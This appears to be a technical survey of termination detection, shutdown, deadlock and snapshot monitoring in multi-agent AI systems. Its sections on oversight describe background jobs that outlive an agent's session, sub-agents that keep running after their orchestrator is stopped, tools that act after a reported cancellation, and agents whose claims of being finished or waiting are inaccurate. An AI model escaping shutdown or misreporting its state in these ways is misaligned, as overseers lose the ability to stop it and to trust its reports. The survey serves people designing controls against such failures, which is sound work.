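The other alternative is to divide up a fixed weight, as in Huang's *Detecting Termination of Distributed Computations by External Agents* (1989). The orchestrator starts with a weight of 1. Each sender attaches part of its weight to its message, the receiver adds that part to its own, and an agent that goes idle returns all its weight to the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator sends the coder a task with weight 1/2 and the reviewer one with 1/4, keeping 1/4 itself. The coder sends the tester a message with weight 1/4, goes idle and returns its other 1/4. The reviewer finishes and returns its 1/4. The orchestrator now has 3/4, so even if every agent is idle, the message to the tester is still outstanding. When the tester has finished and returned the last 1/4, the total is 1 and the work is finished. An agent that receives ten messages before it goes idle returns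 their combined weight in one message, where the Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm would need ten acknowledgements. The weakness is that repeated splitting produces very small numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a total that is 2⁻⁵⁴ short of 1 can round up to 1, and the orchestrator would then announce completion too early. Exact fractions avoid this. *Termination detection* also describes a way for an agent that is running low to create extra weight, which it may use only after the orchestrator has acknowledged the increase.

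In their basic forms, none of the three methods can handle crashes. If an agent crashes before sending its acknowledgement, or while holding the token or some of the weight, the orchestrator waits forever. Fokkink and colleagues repair Safra's algorithm by keeping a separate count for each process and sending a backup token after a crash. This adds one extra message per crash. An automated check of all the possible runs of a model of the algorithm found a subtle bug in the version they had published earlier. The repaired algorithm also assumes that crashed processes never return and that the others never wrongly suspect a crash. The first assumption fails for agents that an operator restarts from a saved state. In *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal prove that the problem has no solution if processes can crash and recover. Under certain conditions,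 one can still build a detector that makes only a finite number of mistakes, but an orchestrator that uses it can't be sure that any particular "finished" is right.

### Work that sends no acknowledgement

A more common problem with AI agents is that some of their work never enters the tree. The two background programs that Ash left running, for example, would never have acknowledged anything. Shapira and colleagues note that scheduled jobs in OpenClaw can run in separate sessions, so someone who watches only the agent's main session may miss them. The algorithm also assumes that only a message can wake an idle process, but a clock can wake a scheduled job. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a stored password or a half-completed transaction with an outside service can still cause something to happen when every process is idle.

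The simplest remedy is to treat starting a job as sending a message. The program that runs the agent adds 1 to the agent's counter when a job starts and subtracts 1 when it exits. *Quine* (2026) comes close to this by running each agent as an ordinary operating-system process. A parent can wait for a child's exit status, which serves as an acknowledgement, but it can also leave the child running in the background and continue. A job that checks for new messages every minute never exits, so the orchestrator would never report that the work had finished, which would be correct until someone deleted the job.

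Outside services are harder to include. Suppose an agent places an order with a company whose system offers no way to check for pending actions or block them. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can then be both reliable and complete, because the evidence looks the same whether nothing is pending or a delayed action is still to come. An observer that sometimes reports "finished" will sometimes be wrong, while one that never does will miss the cases where the work is over. Their protocol adds the verdict "indeterminate" for such cases and never treats a timeout as success.

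Some systems do not distinguish between these outcomes. The control program in *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system in which several agents research a question together, waits until either every task has ended and every agent is idle, or a time limit expires (300 seconds by default). A time limit is sensible, but reaching it does not show that the agents have finished, so the log should record which condition ended the wait.

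### Agents that stop too early, or never

An agent can also report that it is done while its sub-agents are still running. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide when to stop. Several, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, treat a turn with no tool requests as the agent's final output. Under that rule, an agent that starts a tester in the background and then writes "the tests are running" counts as finished.

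The Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm handles this case well, as long as nobody mistakes the agent's reply for an acknowledgement. The reply shows only that the agent has gone idle. The agent's counter still includes its message to the tester, so the program that runs the agent withholds the acknowledgement until the tester is done. The orchestrator may read the reply before then, but it won't declare the work finished. However, one false acknowledgement can make it do so too soon. Even a correct acknowledgement doesn't show that the work was done well, or that a model's claim to have completed its task is true.

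The algorithm can report that the work has finished even if the agents completed nothing. Suppose the coder and the reviewer are deadlocked over a lost draft. If the draft's acknowledgement never arrives, the coder's counter stays at 1 and the orchestrator keeps waiting. But if the reviewer acknowledged the draft and then lost it from its shortened history, both agents can be idle with counters of zero, and the orchestrator announces that the work has finished. Matocha and Camp classify both termination and deadlock as *quiescence*, a state in which every process is waiting and no messages remain. To tell the two apart, an orchestrator has to check whether the result it asked for exists.

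By contrast, the algorithm reports a livelocked task as "not finished". Suppose the orchestrator has given the coder a task, and the coder and the reviewer keep arguing over variable names. The reviewer joins the tree under the coder with each new draft and leaves after each complaint, while the orchestrator's counter stays at 1. The counter would also stay at 1 if the coder were running a useful three-hour test. The report is true in both cases, and it would not change however long the argument continued.

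The algorithm is therefore a poor loop detector on its own, but it is useful as part of one. If the work stays within the tree and every acknowledgement is accurate, it never signals completion too early, so a loop detector can ignore any group that has finished. For unfinished groups, the counters show which branch is outstanding. If only the coder's branch is still open after three hours, an overseer knows to read the messages in that branch, but still needs a time limit or a progress measure to decide whether to intervene.

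### Sending a stop order down the tree

When someone intervenes, stopping only the orchestrator may make things worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how sub-agents can "continue running invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervising agent is gone. It recommends *recursive shutdown*, in which an orchestrator told to stop passes the order on to its sub-agents. It also recommends limiting each agent's lifespan and capping the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

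The Dijkstra–Scholten tree can carry a stop order down and the confirmation back up. An agent that receives the order refuses new tasks, passes the order on and ends its own work. It then waits for its counter to reach zero before it acknowledges the task it was originally given. The orchestrator should exit only when its own counter reaches zero, which means that every other agent in the tree has stopped. An agent also has to know where to send the order, which a counter alone does not record. Misra and Chandy's version keeps a list of the other processes with which a process has unfinished business, and an agent could use that list to pass the order on. The list should be stored outside the agent, since an operator who has to kill an unresponsive agent would otherwise lose track of its sub-agents.

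A stop order can overtake a task that is already on its way. In the example above, if the order reaches the reviewer just before m5 and the reviewer keeps no record of it, m5 will start the reviewer working again. Both messages should therefore carry the same job number, so that the reviewer can reject any task for a job it has recorded as cancelled. The number also lets an agent that works for several orchestrators stop only the cancelled job. Zhu and Wang point out that shutting down everything below one orchestrator could interrupt legitimate work that a shared agent is doing for another.

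*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, can cancel a single task but has no command to cancel all tasks, and it doesn't guarantee that cancelling will work. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of iterations. An operator who wants recursive shutdown on either would have to build much of it.

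An agent might also confirm too early that it has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks with small scripted workflows that involved no language model. In every framework, Khan found a case where a tool took effect, for example by sending an email, after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread that the framework could not interrupt. Three of these five cancelled cleanly when the tool was written to be interruptible. Agents should therefore acknowledge a stop order only once their tools have actually stopped.

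A recursive shutdown also can't start if the orchestrator crashes before it sends the order. The limited lifespan helps here because orphaned agents stop without being told. A fixed limit would also end healthy work that takes longer than expected, so it is better for each parent to keep renewing its sub-agents' permission to run. If permission lasts five minutes, an agent three levels below a crashed orchestrator could keep running for up to fifteen minutes after the crash, since each level may renew the next just before its own permission runs out. Until then, the caps limit the number of orphans and how much they can use.

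Actions that the agents have already handed to an outside service need to be blocked separately. In a small test by Zhu and Wang, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through when the controller only cancelled the task. The action was stopped only when the receiving service had also been told to reject anything that relied on the old authorisation.

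## Agents that wait for one another: the dining philosophers test

An open branch in the Dijkstra–Scholten tree may contain agents that are working or agents that are all waiting for each other, and the counters look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an overseer needs to know who is waiting for whom. The standard problem for studying this comes from an exercise Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other, and none of them can eat until someone does.

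One remedy, *resource ordering*, numbers the forks from 1 to 5 and has every philosopher take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. In a circle of waiting philosophers, each would then hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one. The numbers would have to keep rising all the way round and back to the start, which is impossible. Another remedy, *symmetry breaking*, makes at least one philosopher behave differently from the rest, for example by reaching for the right fork first.

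### Five language models at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. An episode lasts up to 30 time steps. At each step, a philosopher sees the state of its two forks and chooses one of four actions: take the left fork, take the right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. A philosopher who has both forks eats automatically and then puts them down. In simultaneous mode, all five choose before seeing what the others do, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. In sequential mode, they take turns, and each sees the result of the previous move. The standard instructions name the dining philosophers problem and tell the models to avoid deadlock.

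Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes per condition. The table gives the share of episodes they counted as deadlocked, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Player | Simultaneous moves | Sequential moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
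| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

The intervals are wide because there were so few episodes, and GPT-5.2 can't be distinguished from random play. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, and the factors that changed the rates are more informative.

### What took Gemini from 90% to zero

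Hasan and BusiReddyGari took Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst, and varied the set-up while keeping the moves simultaneous.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| Instructions that state no goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
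| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two now and then | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

The fixed order did best among the groups of five. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. At least two neighbours therefore always reach for the same fork first, so all five can never hold one fork each. The rule adds only one paragraph of instructions, whereas three rounds of messages took four to five times as many model calls. The rule is also proven to prevent this deadlock, which makes its result of zero deadlocks more reliable than the other zeros. Without a proof, twenty episodes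 with no deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

The advice to wait now and then, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari call symmetry breaking, is a weaker remedy. It can fail because all five may happen to wait and then grab together. The groups that followed it also ate slightly less than random players, who ate 0.30 meals per step. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a rule that makes philosopher 0 miss some meals, but the instructions they print contain no such rule, and the waiting itself seems a more likely cause.

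They conclude that whether a group deadlocks depends on the protocol, not the model's capability. The protocol's effect is well supported, at least for Gemini. Ruling out capability goes too far, since under the same protocol GPT-5.2's interval lies entirely below those of Grok, Llama and Gemini.

The result for ten philosophers probably doesn't carry over to agents that lock files. Neighbours at a round table share only one fork, so two of them can't block each other by themselves. A circular wait has to include everyone, and a single philosopher out of step prevents it. A group of ten is more likely to include such a philosopher, and even the random players' deadlock rate fell from 13.3% to zero. But any two agents that lock files can deadlock over two files. *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, Knapp's 1987 survey, reports that in typical applications over 90% of circular waits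 involve only two parties. Five agents form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so adding agents to a team that shares files should make deadlock more likely.

### What the deadlock rate measures

DPBench counts an episode as deadlocked if, at the end of any step, every fork is taken and no philosopher has two. A strict deadlock also requires that philosophers never let go of a fork while waiting, which is one of the four conditions that Coffman and colleagues listed. DPBench's philosophers can put their forks down, so the state need not last. If five random players each pick one of the four actions at random, there is a 76% chance (1 − (3/4)⁵) that at least one puts its fork down in the next step. They would almost surely leave the state within a few steps, so none of the episodes counted in the random players' 13.3% deadlock rate can have been a deadlock in the strict sense.

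Episodes that run out of time can also count as deadlocks. This explains Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate in sequential mode, where taking turns should have made the task easier. According to the action logs, its philosophers chose to wait in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and otherwise kept reaching for forks that were taken. Gemini's deadlock rate was 0%, but its groups ate about as much as Claude's, averaging 0.057 meals per step against Claude's 0.078, a difference within the margin of error.

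The time-out rule is unclear. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say in one place that an episode times out if any philosopher has not eaten the target number of meals, and in another that it times out if there has been no progress for the whole episode. By their formula, Gemini's 30 sequential episodes produced about 51 meals in total. All five philosophers could therefore have eaten in at most ten episodes, so at least twenty should have timed out under the first version of the rule. None did, so either the rule or the meal figures must differ from the description.

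The measure also does not distinguish deadlock from livelock. Suppose all five philosophers take their left fork, see that the right one is gone, put the left one down, and try again. They can repeat this fifteen times in an episode. Everyone is active and nobody eats, which is a livelock, but DPBench would record a deadlock at the first step. Forcing one philosopher to let go of a fork would fix a deadlock, but in this livelock everyone already lets go every other step, so someone needs to pause for a different length of time than the others. Recording how long each flagged state lasted, and whether anyone moved during it, would distinguish the two.

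### Drawing who waits for whom

Operating systems and databases look for deadlock in a *wait-for graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each waiting process to the process it waits for. If every process needs everything it has asked for, a deadlock exists exactly when some of the arrows form a cycle. Suppose the coder needs a file that the reviewer has locked, the reviewer needs one that a tester has locked, and the tester needs one that the coder has locked. The graph is then the cycle coder → reviewer → tester → coder.

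A lock manager that handles every request can draw this graph from its own records. Agents on different machines may have no such manager. Chandy, Haas and Misra, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, solved this case in 1983 with an algorithm that never assembles the graph in one place. It uses short messages called *probes*, each of the form (i, j, k), which means that process i started the search and process j is now passing it to process k, for which j is waiting. With each agent on its own machine, the search runs as follows:

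1. The coder has been blocked for a while, so its program sends the probe (coder, coder, reviewer).
2. The reviewer is blocked too. Its program records that the coder depends on the reviewer, and sends (coder, reviewer, tester).
3. The tester's program does the same and sends (coder, tester, coder).
4. The coder's program receives a probe that it started itself, and reports a deadlock.

If the tester had been working, its program would have discarded the probe, and the search would have ended without an alarm. If the tester blocked on the coder's file a minute later, it would start its own search, and that probe would return to it. The search can therefore find the circle when it is started by whichever agent's wait completes it.

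An agent outside the circle can also be stuck. Suppose a fourth agent, which writes documentation, is waiting for the coder. Its probe goes round the other three agents and reaches the coder a second time, where the coder's program discards it as a duplicate. The fourth agent's own search therefore never detects the deadlock, and it finds out only if the coder's program notifies it, as Chandy and colleagues suggest.

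One search needs at most one probe for each ordered pair of processes that communicate, which is 90 for ten agents that all talk to each other. The programs around the agents handle the probes without any model calls, and most probes are sent while agents are idle. Starting a search only after an agent has been blocked for some minimum time avoids most unnecessary searches.

The graph can't show a livelock. In the argument over variable names, for example, one of the two agents is always working, so the arrows never form a lasting circle. Because of the halting problem, no method can recognise every agent that is waiting for a computation that will never end, so Chandy and colleagues treat such an agent as not deadlocked.

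### Waiting for everyone or for anyone

A circle of waiting processes proves a deadlock only if each process needs all the replies it is waiting for. Suppose the coder has asked both the reviewer and the tester for comments and will continue as soon as either answers. The reviewer is waiting for the coder, so there is a circle, but the tester is still working and may answer. The group is deadlocked only if the tester also starts waiting for the coder or the reviewer, because then none of the three can continue.

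In this case, the structure to look for is a *knot*. A process is in a knot if every process reachable from it by following arrows can also reach it. Chandy and colleagues find such deadlocks with a second algorithm, which adapts the Dijkstra–Scholten method. A blocked process sends a query to every process it is waiting for. A blocked recipient passes the query on and replies only after all its own queries have been answered, while a working recipient doesn't reply. If the first process gets a reply to every query, none of the processes it depends on can act, and it is deadlocked.

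In their example, process 1 waits for 2 or 3, process 2 waits for 4, and process 3 waits for 1 or 4. Process 4 sends a message to 3 and then starts waiting for 2. Processes 2 and 4 are now deadlocked, but process 1 is not, because the message will wake process 3. Once awake, process 3 does not answer process 1's query, so process 1 correctly never reports a deadlock. This accuracy requires up to one reply for every query, for a total of up to 180 messages among ten agents.

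Real waits often mix the two, as in "the reviewer's approval, and test results from either tester". Knapp knew of no familiar graph structure that captured deadlock in this case. Barbosa and Benevides later defined one, which they call a b-knot.

An agent that waits with a time limit is also waiting for any one of several things, since either a reply or the end of the time limit will make it resume. It can't be permanently stuck, but it can give up and ask again forever, which turns a deadlock into a livelock that the graph no longer shows.

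### Phantom deadlocks

An overseer that draws the graph from reports can see a circle that never existed, which Knapp calls a *phantom deadlock*. Suppose the coder, who holds the source file, reports that it is waiting for the reviewer's test file. The reviewer then releases the test file and the coder resumes work, but the update is slow to reach the overseer. Meanwhile, the reviewer asks for the source file and reports that it is waiting for the coder. The two reports were both true when sent, but together they form a circle, even though the coder is working and will soon release the source file.

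The probe algorithm avoids this error because each step relies on first-hand information. The reviewer's program knows whether the reviewer has already released the test file, and if so it ignores the coder's probe. Getting such details right has proved difficult, though. Knapp lists several published algorithms that missed real deadlocks or reported phantoms, although their inventors had all "proved" them correct. One of them, by Obermarck, ran in the database System R and could report phantoms because each site recorded its part of the graph at a different time. (A consistent snapshot would have prevented that.)

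Databases commonly follow a rule called *two-phase locking*, under which a transaction that has released any lock may not take another. The reviewer in the example broke this rule. Knapp notes that if every transaction follows it, a phantom deadlock can arise only when a transaction ends unexpectedly and drops its locks. That is a large exception for AI agents, because people cancel them, they reach time limits and their model calls fail. With such interruptions, no method can guarantee that every deadlock it reports is real.

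Checking a circle twice before acting removes most phantoms. If every wait has its own number and the same waits appear in two rounds of reports in a row, then all of them existed together at the moment between the rounds. A real deadlock will still be there in the second round, so it passes the test. The check adds one more round of messages, which is a small burden compared with stopping an agent that has done twenty minutes of good work.

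### One program that sees every wait

Out-of-date reports are not a problem if the program that makes agents wait also looks for circles. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for teams of characters in two video games. One language model writes a plan for the whole team in a single call, and an ordinary program carries it out. Each character gets a list of steps, which may include waiting until a named teammate has started or finished a particular step. The program keeps a wait-for graph, checks it for circles at every frame of the game, and asks the model for a new plan when it finds one.

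The check takes little computation because a circle can form only when an arrow is added. When character i starts waiting for character j, the program follows the arrows from j to see whether they lead to i. If each character waits for at most one other, this takes no more steps than there are characters.

The circle check handles two kinds of wait badly. The first is a wait for an object, such as a pot of soup that isn't ready. If nobody is going to fill the pot, the character is stuck even though there is no circle, and SyncPlan leaves such cases to a separate detector of outdated plans or to the time limit. The second is a wait with conditions joined by "or". A character in a circle may still be able to continue if another of its conditions can be met, so the check can raise a false alarm. This adds one unnecessary planning call, which seems acceptable in a game. You et al. compare versions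 with and without the detector of outdated plans, but their main comparisons include no version without the circle check, so they don't show how much the check contributes.

### Locks held for minutes

In databases, deadlocks are rare enough that stopping and restarting one transaction does little harm. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that this does not carry over to AI agents. A database transaction may hold a lock for five milliseconds, but an agent that keeps its locks while the model thinks may hold one for five minutes, which gives other agents much longer to start waiting for it. Agents also read far more than they need, such as a whole code repository, and each read takes a lock.

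Lyu and colleagues tested two-phase locking on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than any in DPBench. The trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks each, and running the two agents side by side was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other. These are real deadlocks, because the software holds the locks and the agents can't release them. But the researchers chose pairs of tasks that would make the agents conflict, so the 0.81 figure doesn't measure how often deadlock occurs in ordinary work.

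In one deadlock they describe, agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version on a cluster, and agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, called geo. Both began by reading widely, which locked what they read against changes by others. A then needed to change geo, which B had read, and B needed to add its trial copy to the list of services, which A had read. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other. The lock manager stopped B, undid its work and let A finish, and B started over. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds for doing the two tasks one after the other.

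Detecting the problem was easier here than resolving it. Undoing B's work was possible only because Lyu and colleagues had given each tool a way to reverse its effects, which no one can do for an email or a payment. The same agent may also have to start over repeatedly. Lyu and colleagues stopped any trial in which this happened five times in a row and counted it as a failure.

Their own system, CoAgent, uses no locks. Agents work at the same time, and when one changes something that another has read, the software notifies the other, which decides whether its plan needs repair. If notifications go both ways, this can also fail. Suppose x and y are both 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. Both write 4, each learns of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on without end. CoAgent prevents this livelock by ranking the agents at the start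 and notifying each agent only of changes made by agents with higher priority. In the example, the higher-ranked agent sets x to 4 and is done, and the other corrects y to 2. The fixed order prevents circular notifications, just as numbering the forks prevents circular waiting. On the ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent after the other. In five of the hundred trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

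### Waits that exist only in prose

All of these methods need a list of who is waiting for whom. Chandy et al. warn that their algorithm may fail if a process has incorrect information about which processes it is waiting for. AI agents often have no such list. Suppose the coder writes, "I'll start once you have confirmed the interface," and the reviewer replies, "Happy to confirm as soon as I see a draft." Both then end their turns. Neither has locked a file or made a call that is still open, so the wait-for graph has no arrows, and termination detection would report that the work has finished. Only the text of the two messages shows that each is waiting for the other. You et al. describe the same problem in plans written in free text, where the software that carries out the plan can't reliably verify or enforce a dependency stated in a sentence.

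Monitoring what agents do instead of what they write reveals only some of the waits between them. Lyu and colleagues cite measurements from another system, S-Bus, which uses network traffic to infer what agents have read. On one set of programming tasks, it missed 74% of the reads. A lock manager that relied on such records would miss most of the reads that can lead to a deadlock. An agent that checks a shared folder every minute for its colleague's file is also hard to detect, because it looks busy to the software and nothing records that it is waiting.

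Agents' own announcements are an unreliable substitute. In the DPBench episodes with three rounds of messages, Gemini's philosophers acted as they had announced 76.2% of the time. If agents reported their waits with the same accuracy, an overseer who drew the graph from those reports would get about one arrow in four wrong, and would get all three arrows in a circle of three right less than half the time (0.762³ ≈ 0.44).

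Giving agents a "wait" tool is safer. The caller names the other agent and the result it needs, and the tool pauses the caller until that result arrives. The arrow is then accurate, because the caller really is blocked. But the tool records a wait only when an agent calls it, so an agent that just ends its turn with "let me know when you're ready" still leaves no arrow.

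## The cost of seeing the whole system: the Chandy–Lamport snapshot

To catch agents that have agreed only in prose to wait for each other, an overseer may decide to examine the state of every agent and every message still in transit. Asking the agents one after another isn't reliable, because it can make a working group look idle or produce an overall state that the system was never in.

Suppose a coder and a reviewer share a budget of 120 units and can transfer units to each other by message. The coder has 80 units and the reviewer has 40. The coder then sends the reviewer 20. If an overseer asks the coder for its balance just before the transfer and asks the reviewer just after it arrives, the answers are 80 and 60, for a total of 140. If the overseer asks both while the transfer is in transit, the answers are 60 and 40, for a total of 100.

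### Recording the state with markers

The algorithm that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985 gets the total right without a shared clock and without pausing anyone. It treats each connection as two channels, one in each direction. Messages may take any finite time, but the channels must not lose or corrupt them and must deliver them in the order sent. CSE138 Notes' *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, a set of course notes, adds that no process may crash. The algorithm uses a special message called a *marker*, and the rules are:

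1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel that the marker came through as empty, and sends markers on all its outgoing channels.
3. After recording its own state, a process notes every message that arrives on each remaining incoming channel until that channel's marker arrives. Those messages were in transit.
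4. The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel.

In this trace, the reviewer starts the snapshot while the 20 units are in transit.

| Step | Event | Coder has | Reviewer has | In transit | Newly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coder has just sent the reviewer 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | – |
| 2 | Reviewer records its balance and sends the coder a marker | 60 | 40 | 20 | Reviewer: 40 |
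| 3 | The 20 units reach the reviewer | 60 | 60 | 0 | In transit to reviewer: 20 |
| 4 | The marker reaches the coder, which records its balance and sends a marker back | 60 | 60 | 0 | Coder: 60; in transit to coder: 0 |
| 5 | The coder's marker reaches the reviewer, which stops noting messages | 60 | 60 | 0 | – |

The recorded amounts are 40, 20 and 60, which add up to 120. If the coder had started the snapshot instead, its marker would have reached the reviewer after the 20 units, and the reviewer would have recorded a balance of 60 and an empty channel. If the marker could overtake the 20 units, the reviewer would record a balance of 40 and an empty channel, and 20 units would be missing. The channels therefore have to keep messages in order.

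AI agents don't always communicate through channels like these. Emails can arrive out of order, although numbering them would let the receiving program sort them. Shared files are a bigger problem, because the algorithm assumes that processes share no memory. But Lyu and colleagues note that agents read and change shared resources only through tool calls, so the program that handles those calls can take part in the snapshot as one more process. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents, similarly routes external tool calls through a proxy so that it can capture an agent's local and remote state together. It saves this state in the background while the model generates text.

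### What a snapshot can settle

In *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008) draw each process as a line with its events in order. A *cut* picks one point on each line, dividing the events into past and future. It is *consistent* if every message received in the past was also sent in the past. The total of 140 comes from an inconsistent cut, whose past includes the reviewer receiving a transfer but not the coder sending it. The cut behind the total of 100 is consistent, but the overseer left out the message in transit. The markers prevent both inconsistent cuts and this omission.

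Even a correct snapshot can show a state that never occurred. Suppose the coder in the trace sends the reviewer another 5 units between steps 3 and 4. The coder then records 55, and the reviewer records 25 units as in transit. The total is still 120, but the reviewer already had 60 units when the coder reached 55, so the two never held the recorded 55 and 40 at the same time.

That state could have occurred if the coder had sent the 5 units slightly earlier. Chandy and Lamport prove that any state their algorithm records could likewise have occurred. They reorder the events during the snapshot. Wherever an event that follows one process's recording comes directly before an event that precedes another's, they swap the two. The swap would be impossible only if the later event were the receipt of a message sent in the earlier one. That cannot happen, because the message would arrive behind a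 marker, so the receiver would already have recorded its state. After enough swaps, the events form a possible path from the real state at the start of the snapshot to the real state at the end, and that path passes through the recorded state.

This is enough to detect a stable property, such as deadlock. If the recorded state is a deadlock, the system is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends, because its state at that point is reachable from the recorded one. A wait-for graph based on a snapshot therefore contains no phantom deadlocks, as long as nobody cancels an agent and no wait times out. If the recorded state is not a deadlock, the system wasn't deadlocked when the snapshot began, but it may have become deadlocked by the end, so the overseer has to repeat the check periodically.

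A single snapshot can't distinguish a livelock from a healthy exchange, but two can at least show a lack of progress. Suppose each agent counts the drafts it has merged, and the counts add up to 12 in each of two snapshots taken an hour apart. Since the counts can only rise, the team merged nothing between the end of the first snapshot and the start of the second. If a single program keeps the count, the overseer can read it twice instead of taking snapshots.

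### Cheap to record, expensive to read

A snapshot needs one marker per channel. If 256 agents can all message each other, the snapshot needs 256 × 255 = 65,280 markers. If 255 of them communicate only with an orchestrator, it needs 510. Like acknowledgements and probes, markers need no model calls. At 100 bytes each, 65,280 markers total about 6.5 megabytes.

Reading a snapshot can be expensive. If each of the 256 agents has a context of 200,000 tokens, a monitoring model has to read 51.2 million tokens per snapshot, spread over many calls. At $10 per million tokens, one snapshot costs $512, and one every ten minutes costs over $3,000 an hour. These figures are illustrative. An agent's context normally grows by adding text at the end, so the monitor can cut the cost sharply by reading only what is new. If each agent has added 5,000 tokens since the last snapshot, the monitor reads 1.28 million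 tokens, for about $13. It then has to retain what it read before, and it may have to reread contexts that a program has shortened.

Detecting termination or deadlock may not require a model to read anything. An ordinary program can check 256 short records of whether each agent is idle, what it is waiting for and which messages are in transit. The large bill comes when the evidence exists only in the agents' text, because a model then has to read it.

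### Logs, timestamps, samples and task lists

An overseer can save money by looking at less, for example at a central log of messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records model calls and both ends of each message between agents. If such a log is complete, an overseer can find consistent cuts in it afterwards without markers. But many logs are incomplete. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each of five agents writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs. On Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found no tracing across agents, only a log of recent entries that users have to keep fetching. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a trace also misses any tool that nobody has set up to report to it, and may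 record what an agent declared instead of what happened.

Log timestamps are an unreliable way to tell what an agent knew when it acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that merges a code change after receiving a report that the tests passed. A later test has already failed, but the report of that failure is still in transit. In a log sorted by sending time, the agent appears to have ignored a failure that it could not have known about. The same problem can affect a loop detector, because an agent that repeats a question may be ignoring the answer or may not have received it yet.

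*Causal timestamps* can distinguish these cases. Each agent keeps a list with one counter per agent, adds 1 to its own counter at every event, and attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver compares this list with its own and keeps the larger value for each agent. An agent's list shows how many of every other agent's events it could have known about. Bollig's software also attaches the latest known values of the conditions it monitors. In a benchmark, this added 1.1 kilobytes to each message with 2 agents and 17.0 kilobytes with 32, and processing each event took less than a millisecond. None of this data has to pass through a model, so it uses no tokens. However, an agent's list contains nothing new about an agent whose messages have stopped arriving, directly or through others. It also misses any influence through shared files, unless the program that manages the files attaches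 timestamps too. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) explains that tracing tools that record only the start and end of each call may report dependencies that don't exist or miss real ones.

Sampling 16 of the 256 contexts at random would cut the monitor's reading from 51.2 million tokens to 3.2 million. But if two particular agents are stuck in a loop, the sample has only a 1 in 272 chance of including both, and about a 12% chance of including at least one. Sampling conversations instead of agents would be better, because the monitor would read both sides of each conversation it samples. A sample of recent text can also miss the cause of a problem. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes how an outdated memory entry at step 3 can lead to a failure at step 18.

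The easiest view of the system to get is the orchestrator's task list, which already exists. It shows which agent has each task and what each agent last reported. It leaves out messages between sub-agents and any background jobs they didn't report, and a task marked "done" may be unfinished.

### Agents from different organisations

All these views get worse when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote, the supplier's agent asks a shipping company's agent, and that agent asks the buyer's agent to confirm the order before it will name a price. The buyer's log shows a request to the supplier and an apparently unrelated question from the shipping company, and none of the three logs shows the circle.

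A snapshot would not help unless all three companies took part. An outside agent that doesn't understand markers never sends one back, so the snapshot never completes. A company can take a snapshot of only its own agents, but even if they are all idle, a message from outside can restart them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a customer can't force an outside provider's agent to produce traces.

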